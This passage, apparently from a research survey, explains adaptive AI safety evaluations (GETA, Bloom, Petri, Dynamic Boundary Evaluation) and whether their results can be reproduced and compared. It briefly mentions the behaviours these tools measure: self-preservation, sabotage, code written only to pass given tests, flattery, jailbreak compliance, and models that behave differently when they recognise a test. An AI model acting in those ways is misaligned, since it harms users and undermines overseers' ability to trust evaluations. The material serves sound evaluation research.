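Most of the improvement over an ordinary adaptive test comes from the new estimation method. Writing new items added about 0.02 to the average, and updating the generator added less than 0.01. With only eight models, neither difference means much. With conventional estimation, the generator did much worse than the bank, probably because errors in estimated difficulty also lead it to write less suitable items next.

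One surprising result was better supported. On social bias, the static test ranked Llama 2 7B last of the eight models, while GETA ranked it first, ahead of the larger Llama 2 70B. Jiang and colleagues examined the two models' responses and found bias in 40 percent of the smaller model's and 81 percent of the larger one's. They suggest that the larger model follows instructions more closely and so picks one of the given options even when both are biased. If so, the items partly measure how closely a model follows the question format.

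### Building questions from earlier failures

In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) show the evaluator model much more of the target's behaviour. The target first takes a static test, such as TruthfulQA or a set of legal questions. The evaluator model then receives a sample of these questions, each marked to show whether the target got it right, with the target's written reasoning for the ones it got wrong. From these it writes a profile of the target, a plain-language hypothesis about where the target fails. For example, the target might misread contract clauses with several exceptions. The evaluator model then writes a new question to test the hypothesis.

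A second model, the verifier, checks whether each question is correct, belongs to the subject and is hard enough. It rejects 40 to 70 percent of proposals, depending on the subject. A similarity check removes another 20 to 50 percent for being too close to existing questions. If the second range applies to the questions the verifier accepts, about 15 to 48 percent of proposals survive both checks. The evaluator model uses the results to revise the profile, and the loop repeats. The output is a set of new questions and a list of described weaknesses. Producing about 50 accepted questions takes roughly a million input tokens.

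GPT-4o wrote harder legal questions when it was shown which earlier ones the target had failed, and harder ones still when it was also shown the target's reasoning. Asking the evaluator model to check its own questions made no noticeable difference, which is a good reason to use a separate verifier.

Brown and colleagues also asked 20 people to check 20 questions in the TruthfulQA format. On every question, the majority agreed with the verifier about whether it was sound, but individual labellers agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. A check of 20 general-knowledge questions is also weak evidence about whether the legal questions were sound.

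For forecasting, the team found a way to avoid needing an answer key. They ask the target for three probabilities: that event A happens ($p$), that B happens if A does ($q$), and that both happen ($r$). Consistent answers satisfy $pq = r$, and the size of the violation is

$$v = \frac{|pq - r|}{\sqrt{D + \beta}}, \qquad D = pq\,[p(1-q) + q(1-p)] + r(1-r),$$

where $\beta$ is a small constant. If a target answers 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, then $pq$ is 0.3 while $r$ is 0.5, and $v$ comes to about 0.32. No one has to wait to see whether the events happen.

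This procedure starts from the target's ten worst results on 100 existing checks and continues until it has 30 new questions with $v$ above 0.30. The evaluator model then writes about 30 more in the same style. The first 30 were selected because the target failed them, so their failure rate doesn't measure how often the target is inconsistent. The target's answers also vary, so some questions will have crossed the threshold by luck, and asking the same 30 again would probably give a lower average violation.

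### Searching for an even chance

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, Wang and colleagues' method, uses only the target's pass rate on each item. It covers refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal of harmless ones, instruction following, and resistance to pressure to agree with false claims. A new target first takes an adaptive test from the calibrated bank, and the method searches for new items only if the target's estimated ability falls outside the range of the nine reference models.

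The modifications that make a plain request harder come from a fixed list, and each item gets at most three. The search favours requests and modifications that have already produced borderline items, but it keeps trying others. A composer model or a template merges the parts into one item, and the target answers it several times. If the target passes a share $\hat{p}$ of the attempts, the item earns a reward of

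$$r(\hat{p}) = 1 - 2|\hat{p} - 0.5|.$$

The reward is 1 for an item that the target passes half the time and 0 for one that it always passes or always fails. The search tends to use more modifications after an easy item and fewer after a hard one. The composer model receives the request and the modifications but none of the target's answers.

At this point the evaluator knows that the item is borderline for one target, but not where it belongs on the common scale. So the nine reference models answer each new item 40 times, and the method estimates the item's difficulty from their results. Fifty new items require 18,000 responses, not counting the target's own.

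Wang and colleagues tested the search by treating each reference model as the target and finding about 50 borderline items for it. If the search works, the common scale should also predict a pass rate of about one half on those items. In 33 of the 36 combinations of model and category, the average prediction was between 0.39 and 0.63. Stronger models also received harder items, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. The largest miss was for a small DeepSeek model on harmful requests, where the scale predicted a pass rate of 0.83. That model has weaknesses that the others mostly don't share, and a single difficulty scale can't represent them.

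The results for new models are less reassuring. The team tested five models from families outside the reference group, and seven of the 20 combinations of model and category fell outside the reference range. For example, Microsoft's phi-4 had an estimated ability on harmful requests of 2.19 on the full bank and 2.76 on the short adaptive test. After the search added 48 usable items to each, the estimates were 2.26 and 2.80. The gap hardly closed, and it was more than ten times the larger of the two standard errors.

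Those standard errors are calculated as if the item difficulties were known exactly, which is doubtful at abilities so far from those of the reference models. Falcon-H1R-7B ended with an ability of about 3.28 on harmful requests, while the best reference model was at 1.05. Under the method's formula, that reference model has a 10 percent chance of passing an item with a difficulty of 3.28, or about four passes in 40 attempts. The weakest reference model would average less than one pass. The difficulty estimates for the items that matter most for a very safe target therefore depend on a few passes by much less safe models.

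Adversarial search uses a similar loop, but its purpose is to find a failure, so the evaluator revises candidates until a judge reports one or the budget runs out. A reported failure, if the judge is right, proves that the target can fail, but the share of targets that fail depends heavily on the budget. Suppose one target fails on 1 percent of candidates and another on 5 percent, and attempts are independent. After 100 attempts, the chance of finding at least one failure is 63 percent for the first and 99 percent for the second. After 500, it is above 99 percent for both. Jiang and colleagues tried two automated methods of this kind and also couldn't separate the models, because all eight scored close to zero.

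### Scenarios first, conversation afterwards

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts from a behaviour instead of a set of questions. The researcher supplies a seed configuration, which is a file that describes the behaviour and sets the models and other options, along with any example transcripts. Bloom then works in four stages.

1. **Understanding.** The evaluator model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour, including how it arises and why it matters. Later stages reuse this text to stay on topic and to avoid refusing to write the test.
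2. **Ideation.** The evaluator model writes the scenarios. Each one specifies the situation, the simulated user, the target's standing instructions, any tools and an example of how the behaviour might appear. A diversity setting controls how different they are. At 0.2, a set of 50 contains ten distinct scenarios and four variations of each.
3. **Rollout.** A rollout is one conversation or task episode. The evaluator model writes the opening message, reads the target's reply and continues, playing the user and making up the results of any tools. The rollout ends at the turn limit or once the target has shown the behaviour.
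4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and can also score qualities such as realism. Another model, the meta-judge, then reports on the whole set.

Only the rollouts adapt to the target, and only when the conversation has more than one turn. Of the four benchmarks published with Bloom, those on delusions and self-preservation ran for five turns and the one on sabotage ran for 15. The fourth, on models favouring themselves, had a single turn, so it isn't adaptive. Its items could still differ between targets, but only because the evaluator model was given the target's identity in advance and had to include an option labelled as the target's own work.

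In the main validation, Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom can detect a behaviour that is known to be present. They used hidden system prompts to make a Claude model show each of ten unusual behaviours, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects. They ran 50 rollouts on the altered model and 50 on the baseline, and repeated the comparison three times. The models that ran and judged the conversations had no access to the hidden prompts. For nine of the ten behaviours, Bloom clearly separated the altered model from its baseline, with or without example transcripts.

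According to Anthropic, the elicitation rate rose from near 0 to about 70 percent for defending objects, and from about 0 to 44 percent for deferring to users. For writing code that only passes the given tests, it rose from about 39 to 87 percent. Self-promotion was the exception. With examples, the baseline's rate was about 65 percent and the altered model's was 57 percent. The team read the transcripts and concluded that the ordinary model already promotes itself about as often as the altered one.

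This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong behaviour without much help. But the test was easy in one respect, because the hidden prompt told the target to act out the same description of the behaviour that was in the seed configuration. A behaviour that emerges from training may not match the researcher's description so closely. Most of the differences were also large, and the test doesn't show how small a difference Bloom could detect.

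### Conversations that branch

In Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the situation itself can change in response to the target. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a Petri run begins with a seed instruction specifying the kind of audit to carry out. The evaluator model, called the auditor in Petri, then builds the scenario during the conversation, whereas in Bloom it writes the scenario beforehand. The *Bloom* paper recommends Petri for discovering unexpected behaviour and Bloom for measuring how common a known behaviour is.

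The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point, and it can write the beginning of the target's reply. If it sends five messages and then returns to the point after the second, the target no longer sees the last three exchanges, but the auditor can still use what it learned from them. In the earlier notation, the history $h_t$ becomes a tree, and the target sees one branch while the adaptation policy can use all of them. A transcript of the final branch may therefore not explain why the auditor chose its next message.

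Branches also complicate scoring. If a judge counts the worst branch, a target whose auditor rolled back ten times has had more chances to fail than one whose auditor never rolled back. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* simplifies measurement by switching rollback off and limiting each audit to 30 auditor turns. It also drops 32 of the 181 seed instructions supplied with Petri 2.0, some because they don't work in a single branch. These changes give up part of Petri's ability to explore.

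*AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, uses Petri in a more exploratory way. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as auditor, holding three conversations of up to 15 turns for each of 106 default seed instructions, which gave about 318 transcripts per target. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the transcripts, and an AI agent then investigated the 50 most concerning or bizarre. Selecting the worst sixth is a sensible way to find leads, but the share of bad behaviour in those 50 does not measure how common it is overall.

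Giving the auditor more information doesn't reliably help. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes an experiment that gave Petri's auditor either a codebase or transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour. The codebase sometimes reduced how much of the behaviour the auditor elicited, and the transcripts had no convincing benefit. Brown and colleagues, however, found that past answers led to harder questions. The form of the information may explain the difference. Their evaluator model received questions already marked right or wrong and had to state a hypothesis before writing, whereas an auditor given raw transcripts has to work out what matters.

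### How generated items go wrong

An item can be invalid because its answer key is wrong, it has no clear answer, or the judge misreads the response. If the only evidence about an item is that the target failed it, an invalid item looks the same as a hard one. A search for hard items therefore also collects invalid ones, and the problem grows as targets improve.

Suppose that 5 percent of proposed questions have a wrong answer key, and that the target model always fails those but answers 95 percent of the sound ones correctly. Then 51 percent of the questions it fails are invalid. If the target improves to 99 percent on sound questions, that share rises to 84 percent. A verifier that removes 90 percent of the invalid questions and none of the sound ones would reduce these shares to about 10 and 34 percent, so even a good verifier leaves many false failures when the target is very strong.

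GETA is more exposed to this problem than task elicitation, because its algorithm checks the difficulty of new items but not whether they make sense. In one generated ethics item, a woman tells a shirtless boy that he looks handsome, and the question is which virtue or vice this shows. In four attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "appropriateness", "appreciation", "neutral" and "innocuous", and it is unclear which of these should pass.

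Searching for items with a pass rate of one half has a similar problem. If a judge can't tell whether a response is acceptable and picks a verdict at random, the item will look borderline for any target. This doesn't seem to be the main effect in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. When Wang and colleagues estimated each new item's difficulty only from models other than the one it was found for, the items found for stronger models were still harder, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.97. Randomly judged items wouldn't produce that pattern. A judge that makes consistent errors could still distort the scale, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated trials don't remove such bias.

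In conversations, the usual problem is an unrealistic scenario. Bloom's simulated tools have no real consequences, and a target model that notices this may behave differently. Gupta and colleagues report that Grok 4 and several newer Claude models repeatedly showed signs of recognising the test. Bloom's judge can score each transcript for lack of realism, invalidity and the target's awareness of being tested, so researchers can remove flawed transcripts. In a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours itself, removing transcripts with high scores for these problems slightly raised the elicitation rate.

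But this filter works on finished conversations, which include the target's answers. If the target behaves well mainly when it suspects a test, removing those conversations gives a better picture of its ordinary behaviour. If the judge is quicker to call a scenario unrealistic when the target handles it well, the filter exaggerates how often the target misbehaves. An evaluator can't distinguish these explanations from the results alone. Judging scenarios before the target sees them would avoid the judge's bias, but would miss faults that appear only later in the conversation. An evaluator who filters afterwards should report the rate with and without the filter.

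A sound, realistic item can still test something other than the intended behaviour. When Bloom had no example transcripts for the self-preference test, Claude Opus 4.1 as evaluator model tended to produce a different kind of scenario, in which the target was less closely connected to the option it might favour. Gupta and colleagues consider these scenarios valid too, but adding a single example raised the elicitation rate. So two researchers could use the same description and measure somewhat different things. Drift within a conversation is harder to prevent because the evaluator model is trying to elicit the behaviour, which can turn a test of what the target tends to do into a test of what it does under pressure.

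A search that learns from success may also keep returning to the same few topics. As Brown and colleagues' evaluator model searched for inconsistent forecasts from Llama 3.1 70B, the share of questions on sport, politics and economics fell, while the share on technology and AI stayed high. Their similarity check removes near-duplicates, but two questions can look different and still test the same weakness. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation can't go beyond its own lists of requests and modifications. In both cases, a category may have no reported failures because the search barely tried it, so the number of attempts in each category matters as much as the number of failures.

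Finally, the items depend on which model writes them. Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions from the same definition of bias. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant. In the forecasting test, questions written by DeepSeek-R1 produced almost twice the average violation of those written by Llama 3.1 70B. A high failure rate can therefore mean that the target is weak or that the evaluator model is skilled, and a low rate can mean that the evaluator model didn't write a question that exposes the target's failures.

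### What adapts, to what, and when

| Method | What adapts | To what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GETA | The requested difficulty of new items | The target's estimated ability | Every round |
| GETA | The generator itself | Items whose measured difficulty missed the request, across all targets | During the run, once enough misses accumulate |
| Adaptive task elicitation | The profile of weaknesses and the next question | The target's right and wrong answers, its reasoning and the verifier's feedback | After an initial static test, then after each proposal |
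| Dynamic Boundary Evaluation | The choice of items from the bank | The target's estimated ability | After each item |
| Dynamic Boundary Evaluation | The mix of requests and modifications in new items | The target's pass rate on earlier candidates | Only if the target falls outside the reference range |
| Bloom | The user's messages and tool results, and the length of the conversation | The target's replies | Within a rollout, after the scenarios are complete |
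| Petri | The scenario, the messages and the point from which the conversation continues | The target's replies, including those in abandoned branches | Throughout the conversation |

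## What can be reproduced when the items change

An adaptive test usually produces different items each time it runs, so researchers can't check a published score just by repeating the test and looking for the same number. But the score comes from four steps: the evaluator produces the items, the target responds, the judge scores the responses and a formula combines the scores. Researchers can repeat only the last step or start from an earlier one.

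| Task | What the researcher needs | What may differ | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score from the stored judgments | The judgments, the scoring rule and, for an ability score, the item parameters | Almost nothing, apart from rounding | The published number follows from the judgments |
| Judge the stored responses again | Complete transcripts, plus the judge's instructions and settings | The judgments | The score doesn't depend on the judge's chance variation or, if the judge is new, on the choice of judge |
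| Give the stored items to the target again | The exact text the target received, its tools and settings, and access to the same model | The responses and the judgments | The target behaves consistently on these items |
| Regenerate the test from its configuration | The configuration, the software, any item bank and the evaluator model | The items, the responses and the judgments | The procedure gives a similar result with new items |

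The measurements in the studies below fit into these rows, though none of the studies divides the problem in exactly this way. The order of the rows also helps locate the source of a disagreement. If the recomputed score matches the published one but rejudging the same responses gives a different score, the difference comes from the judging, and there is no need to retest the target.

### Checking stored judgments and responses

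Recomputing a score can show how much a result depends on the scoring rule. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. On average, 24.9 percent of prompts received more than one label across the 20 attempts. Using only the stored labels, Larsen then recomputed the figure and got 17.8 percent when partial help counted as compliance and 11.4 percent when it counted as refusal.

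Anyone recomputing ability estimates from an adaptive test needs each item's difficulty and discrimination at the time of the test, as well as the labels, because targets with the same share of passes can have different estimates, as in the earlier example with three items.

Judging the same responses with a different model can change a result more than the usual agreement figures suggest. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 responses from two of the models, and they agreed on 89.1 percent. But most of the responses were plain refusals, which are easy to agree on. The Llama judge found full compliance in 5.6 percent of the responses and the Claude judge in 8.3 percent, so switching from Llama to Claude raised the measured compliance rate by about half.

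A judge can also give the same text different labels or scores when it is run again. Larsen looked at prompts where a model had given five identical responses at temperature 0. The Claude judge gave mixed labels on 9 of 154 such prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B, but on only 1 of 643 for Llama 3.1 8B. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed. Gupta and colleagues had several models judge each of 50 stored Bloom transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5 often did. Because a consistent judge can still be wrong, they separately compared judges with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

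A new judge causes a further problem when the judgments help to choose the items. A researcher can still rescore the stored responses, but if the new judge reverses the verdict on the first item, the procedure might have selected different items after it. The new score may therefore describe a test that the new judge wouldn't have produced. Bloom avoids this problem because its judge scores a conversation only after it has ended.

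Rerunning stored items on the target is simple for single prompts but harder for conversations. If the researcher sends the stored user messages one by one, the target's first reply may differ from the old one, in which case the second message responds to text that isn't in the new conversation. The researcher can instead show the target the stored conversation up to a certain turn, including its old replies, and ask only for the next reply. This keeps the situation the same, but it tests each turn separately and can't show how a new conversation would have developed. None of these studies compares the two methods.

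### How one response redirects the rest

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how quickly two attempts at the same task diverge. They ran coding agents on 500 software problems, ten times in each of twelve configurations. In one case, Qwen3-32B attempted the same task twice at temperature 0 and wrote the same first 93 tokens. In one run, it then wrote that it would search for a particular piece of code, searched a single file, put the change in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it wrote that it would check the source code, searched a whole directory and succeeded.

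Such early splits were normal. For one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature delayed the split but didn't prevent it. These were coding tasks rather than safety tests, and the task stayed the same. In an adaptive safety test, a different reply can also change the evaluator model's next message. That message may differ even after an identical reply, because the evaluator model's output varies too.

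A simple calculation illustrates how small differences add up. If each step of a run repeats with probability $q$, independently of the others, a path of $T$ steps repeats with probability

$$P(\text{same path}) = q^T.$$

With $q = 0.98$, a path of 20 steps repeats with probability of about 0.67. With $q = 0.92$, this falls to about 0.19. These values of $q$ are illustrative, not measured. The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to repeat, but in practice a target that firmly refuses a request may be predictable at every turn, while a borderline conversation may have several turns where the response could differ between runs. The formula also counts a path as changed even if the two runs later return to the same items.

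The right value of $q$ also depends on what the adaptation policy uses as input. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4 percent of Larsen's prompts, but the labels on the five responses matched for 94.9 percent. If the policy uses only the labels, $q = 0.949$ gives a 35 percent chance of repeating 20 steps. If it uses the full text, $q = 0.734$ gives 0.2 percent. Both figures are rough, since they come from separate prompts instead of successive turns, and they are probably too low for a single repeat, because five attempts are less likely to match than two. But they suggest that a test that selects items by label is much easier to repeat than one in which a model reads each reply and writes the next message.

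The path can change without changing the score. In the agent software it was trained with, DeepSWE-preview solved an estimated 52.9 percent of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent every time. It therefore succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about 37 percent of tasks. Its overall score was much steadier, averaging 34.4 percent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across the ten runs, because lucky and unlucky attempts largely cancelled out. Across all twelve configurations, the gap between the best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't reliably reduce it.

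Results on individual tasks don't benefit from this averaging, and runs of longer tasks have more chances to diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports the most variation between runs on complex tasks across several applications and the least on simple tasks in one application.

### Where the differences come from

Sampling is the most obvious reason a prompt's label changes between runs. In Larsen's tests, between 13 and 24 percent of prompts changed label across five random seeds at temperature 1, depending on the model, and 5 to 12 percent still did at temperature 0. Judge noise causes some of the changes at temperature 0, and rounding probably causes the rest. A computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total, which can change the token the model writes when two are almost equally likely.

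The order of these operations depends partly on the inference engine, the software that runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five popular engines and a reference implementation, keeping the models, prompts, settings and hardware the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5 percent with the reference implementation and 61.9 percent with the Ollama engine. On JailbreakBench, which measures how often adversarial prompts succeed, the same model's results differed by 8.9 points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B was consistently robust.

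Two of Ollama's default settings explained much of the mathematics gap. One added an extra token to the start of the prompt, and the other penalised the model for repeating itself. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty in a separate test raised it by 11.7. A researcher who had recorded only the prompt and the temperature would not have known about either setting. Other differences came from optimisations that make the engines faster. These shifted scores on GPQA, a set of 198 science questions, by up to 3.5 points, a net change of seven answers.

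Differences on single items matter more in an adaptive test than these averages suggest. Ollama and the reference implementation produced different answers to 27 percent of the GSM8K questions, though the scores differed by only 16.6 points. Some of these differences cancel out in a static test, but in an adaptive test each one that changes a verdict could also change the next item.

Still, this cause is fairly easy to control for open models. When Pape and colleagues processed one request at a time, most combinations of model and engine had the same accuracy on GSM8K with all twelve random seeds. A researcher who runs the models locally and records the engine, its version and its settings can therefore remove much of the variation. Few papers report enough to do this. Among 2,257 papers that used local models and released no code, only 36 percent named the engine.

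Hosted models give the researcher much less control. Pape and colleagues didn't test them, but they warn that a provider may change the model, the hardware or the route a request takes without the user noticing. They recommend recording the provider, the exact model name, the date, all the settings and any identifier the service returns for its current version. They also recommend repeating important evaluations and treating the results as tied to a date. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found signs of such a change in a hosted target. In an adaptive test, the evaluator model and the judge can change in the same way.

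Providers also withdraw old models. Bloom's four published benchmarks used Claude Opus 4.1 as the evaluator model at every stage, so nobody can regenerate them exactly as specified once that model is withdrawn. None of these studies measured the effect of a retirement, but Gupta and colleagues tested substitutes by having four models conduct conversations from the same scenarios. In one test, the target was instructed to become increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on. This target scored only about 1 point above the ordinary model on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 conducted the conversations, compared with about 6 points when the other three did. A researcher who had to replace the evaluator model with GPT-5 might conclude that the behaviour had almost disappeared. Using an open model as the evaluator would avoid the need for a replacement, if someone keeps a copy.

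Changes to the evaluator's prompts and settings have similar effects. Some of these prompts come with the tool and could change between versions. Bloom's standard instructions, for instance, tell the evaluator model not to fixate on the researcher's examples, and a new version could word this differently. Among the settings that Gupta and colleagues varied, the evaluator's reasoning effort had the largest effect on how four Claude models ranked for favouring themselves. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation and 0.38 when they varied reasoning effort. These values are imprecise because they cover only four models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every configuration.

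### Static tests don't repeat exactly either

Static tests don't always give the same result when rerun, so it would be unfair to compare adaptive tests with an ideal static test that does. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three older open models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's widely used evaluation framework, and compared their results with the official ones item by item. The items matched in 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, though the scores sometimes differed. In the other three, the two runs had no items in common.

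All three involved the same benchmark, Entity-Matching, which uses pairs of product listings. HELM builds a table of possible pairs and draws 1,000 of them with a fixed random seed. Between the official run and the rerun, an update to pandas, a common data-handling library, had changed the order of the rows in the table, so the same seed picked different rows. Both runs numbered their items the same way, so all 1,000 item numbers matched even though the items were all different. Batzner and colleagues discovered this because they matched items by text. When they ran the code with the old library versions, they reproduced the official items.

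A second benchmark, on reasoning, had matching items but very different responses from one model, Pythia-6.9B. In the official results, all of its responses were empty and scored zero. The model had produced text, but each response began with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop. The rerun got responses that scored above zero. Both runs used temperature 0, but HELM had apparently sent the official requests through a hosted service, while the rerun used local software.

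On a third benchmark, WikiFact, about 92 percent of the individual scores agreed for each model. This benchmark samples at temperature 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability $p$ of passing an item, two independent attempts agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1 - p)^2.$$

Agreement is about 0.905 when $p = 0.95$ but only 0.5 when $p = 0.5$. Batzner and colleagues use the formula to explain why agreement can stay below 100 percent even when nothing has gone wrong. The two WikiFact runs weren't quite equivalent, because the official records held one response per item and the rerun held five.

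The formula also implies that the borderline items Dynamic Boundary Evaluation looks for, which a target passes about half the time, are the ones whose results are least likely to repeat. Results on items from a calibrated bank may repeat more often, because a 50% chance of passing can mean there that about half of all models with similar ability pass the item, and any one of those models might pass it every time.

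### Running Bloom again

According to Gupta and colleagues, running Bloom twice from the same seed configuration gives different transcripts. But when they generated three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour in the published benchmarks, the elicitation rate varied little between sets in most cases.

Whether a given variation is small depends on the rate. If the conversations are independent and the true rate is 0.43, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between sets of 100, so a difference of almost 14 points between two such sets would not be strong evidence of a real change. At a true rate of 0.02, the standard deviation is only 1.4 points. Low rates will therefore look stable almost automatically, so steady middling rates are better evidence that Bloom's results repeat.

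In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues repeated the tests for three behaviours five times each. The rate for self-preservation varied the most. They attribute this to longer conversations and to the use of GPT-5 as the judge, which was less consistent than the Claude models. But each of the three tests used a different evaluator model and a different target, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-preservation is inherently harder to measure.

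They also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios with a very low or very high average score gave similar results each time, while those with middling averages varied most. The ten-point scale explains part of this, since a scenario can't average close to 1 if some of its scores are high. But a scenario could average 5 by scoring 5 every time, so the variation suggests that small differences in a conversation can lead the target to score either high or low. Larsen found something similar with fixed prompts, where requests that a model complied with more often also had less stable labels.

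Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to always cite Bloom results together with the seed configuration, for reproducibility. This file supports only the last of the four tasks, regenerating the test. Researchers also need the right version of Bloom and access to the same evaluator model, and can then expect a similar rate from different conversations. With the file alone, they can't recompute the published rate, judge the original conversations again or give the target the same scenarios, because it contains none of the run's scenarios, transcripts or scores. Despite its name, the seed configuration isn't a random seed that would make the models produce the same text again.

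A published seed file isn't always enough to repeat an experiment. When Gupta and colleagues compared four models as evaluators, they started each run from scenarios that an earlier run had produced. They describe the published seed file for this experiment as only representative. Without the stored scenarios, a researcher could run a similar comparison but couldn't repeat the original.

Bloom can support the other tasks if researchers publish more of its output. It exports complete transcripts, which would let others judge the conversations again. For single-turn tests, it can also give every target the same prompts, which makes the items easy to reuse but removes the adaptation.

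A regenerated test that gives a similar rate is in one respect better evidence than an exact repeat, because it shows that the result doesn't depend on one set of scenarios. A different rate is harder to interpret, because the target or the evaluator model may have changed, or the two sets of conversations may differ by chance. If the original scenarios and transcripts are available, a researcher can rejudge the old transcripts to see whether the judge has changed, and rerun the old scenarios to see whether the difference remains. A researcher who has only the seed configuration can't rule out any of these explanations.

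## When scores from different items can be compared

Repeating a test on one model shows how much its score varies between runs, but not whether the score can be compared with another model's. Two models' scores may estimate different things even if both reports use the same name for them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that this undermines many published claims about which system is safer. It focuses on the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves against a model. *Application*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab that builds on this argument, says that two of these rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and the judge makes errors equally often on both models.

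### What each score estimates

Adaptive safety benchmarks mostly report one of three scores.

| Score | What it estimates | What has to match between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model's position on a calibrated scale | The scale, with item difficulties that hold for both models |
| Elicitation rate | How often a particular evaluator gets the behaviour in a particular kind of scenario | The way of writing scenarios, the evaluator, the turn limit, the judge and the threshold |
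| Success within $k$ attempts | The share of harmful requests for which at least one of $k$ attempts works | The requests, the method of attack, $k$ and the judge |

Only the ability score allows for differences between items, because the two-parameter model includes each item's difficulty and discrimination, but those values have to hold for both of the AI models being compared. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, another chapter of the same textbook, discusses items that one group of models passes more often than another group of equal ability. For example, a family of models might pass a jailbreak item because their training data included its wording, not because they are safer in general. If an adaptive test gives many such items to one model and few to the other, their ability estimates will differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

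Raw pass rates on different items aren't comparable, but an evaluator can sometimes correct them. The chapter describes a method that gives more weight to answers on items the adaptive test was unlikely to pick. Suppose a model passes 95 percent of the easy half of a bank and 50 percent of the hard half, or 72.5 percent overall. If the adaptive test draws hard items 90 percent of the time, the model passes 54.5 percent of the items it gets. Weighting each easy item by 5 (0.5 divided by 0.1) and each hard item by 0.56 (0.5 divided by 0.9) brings the average back to 72.5 percent.

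This correction works only if every item has some chance of appearing. The chapter applies it even to a procedure that always picks the most informative item, but such a procedure gives every other item a probability of zero at that step, and no weight can make up for an item that couldn't appear. ATLAS has nearly the same problem, because it picks at random from only five candidates. An evaluator who plans to use these weights should mix in some random draws from the whole bank.

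### How the budget changes the score

If a model fails each attempt with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

| Attempts | Model that fails 5% of attempts | Model that fails 10% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 92% | 99% |

If one report tests the safer model with 50 attempts and another tests the less safe model with 10, the safer model scores 92 percent and the less safe model 65 percent, so the safer model looks worse. It would have the lower score if both reports used the same number of attempts.

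The formula is only valid if attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Adaptive attempts aren't independent, because the evaluator uses each refusal to improve the next attempt. The true chance of a failure can therefore be higher than the formula gives.

When some requests are more likely to cause failures than others, repeated attempts raise the failure rate less. A model might fail 5 percent of attempts because it always fails on the same 5 percent of requests and never on the rest. With fifty attempts per request, it would still fail on only 5 percent of requests, rather than the 92 percent expected if every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of failing. The average failure rate alone is therefore not enough to convert a one-attempt score into a 50-attempt score. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests also reporting how the success rate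 varies between requests, which would let readers estimate the score for any number of independent attempts.

Repetition alone can produce a high score. According to the same chapter, Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 percent of the requests, a rate competitive with sophisticated jailbreak methods.

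*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that more attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of safe responses, with independent errors, it would report at least one failure in 50 attempts on about 40 percent of requests, even for a perfectly safe model.

The turn limit in a conversation is a different kind of budget, because the target can also use the extra turns. In Bloom's tests of self-preference, Gupta and colleagues found that the elicitation rate tended to fall when conversations went beyond one turn. The extra turns gave the target a chance to take back a biased first answer.

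### Sets built from one model's failures

An evaluator can give every model the same items by saving those from one model's adaptive run and reusing them unchanged for the others. But if that run was designed to find failures, the saved items are biased against the model they came from.

Two models, A and B, might each fail 100 items in a pool of 1,000. They are equally safe on this pool, but their weaknesses are unrelated, so they share only about 10 failures. If an evaluator finds all 100 of A's failures and freezes them as a test set, A fails every item while B fails about 10 percent. The evaluator can expose this bias by also searching for B's failures and running each model on the other's set.

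| | Set of A's failures | Set of B's failures |
|---|---|---|
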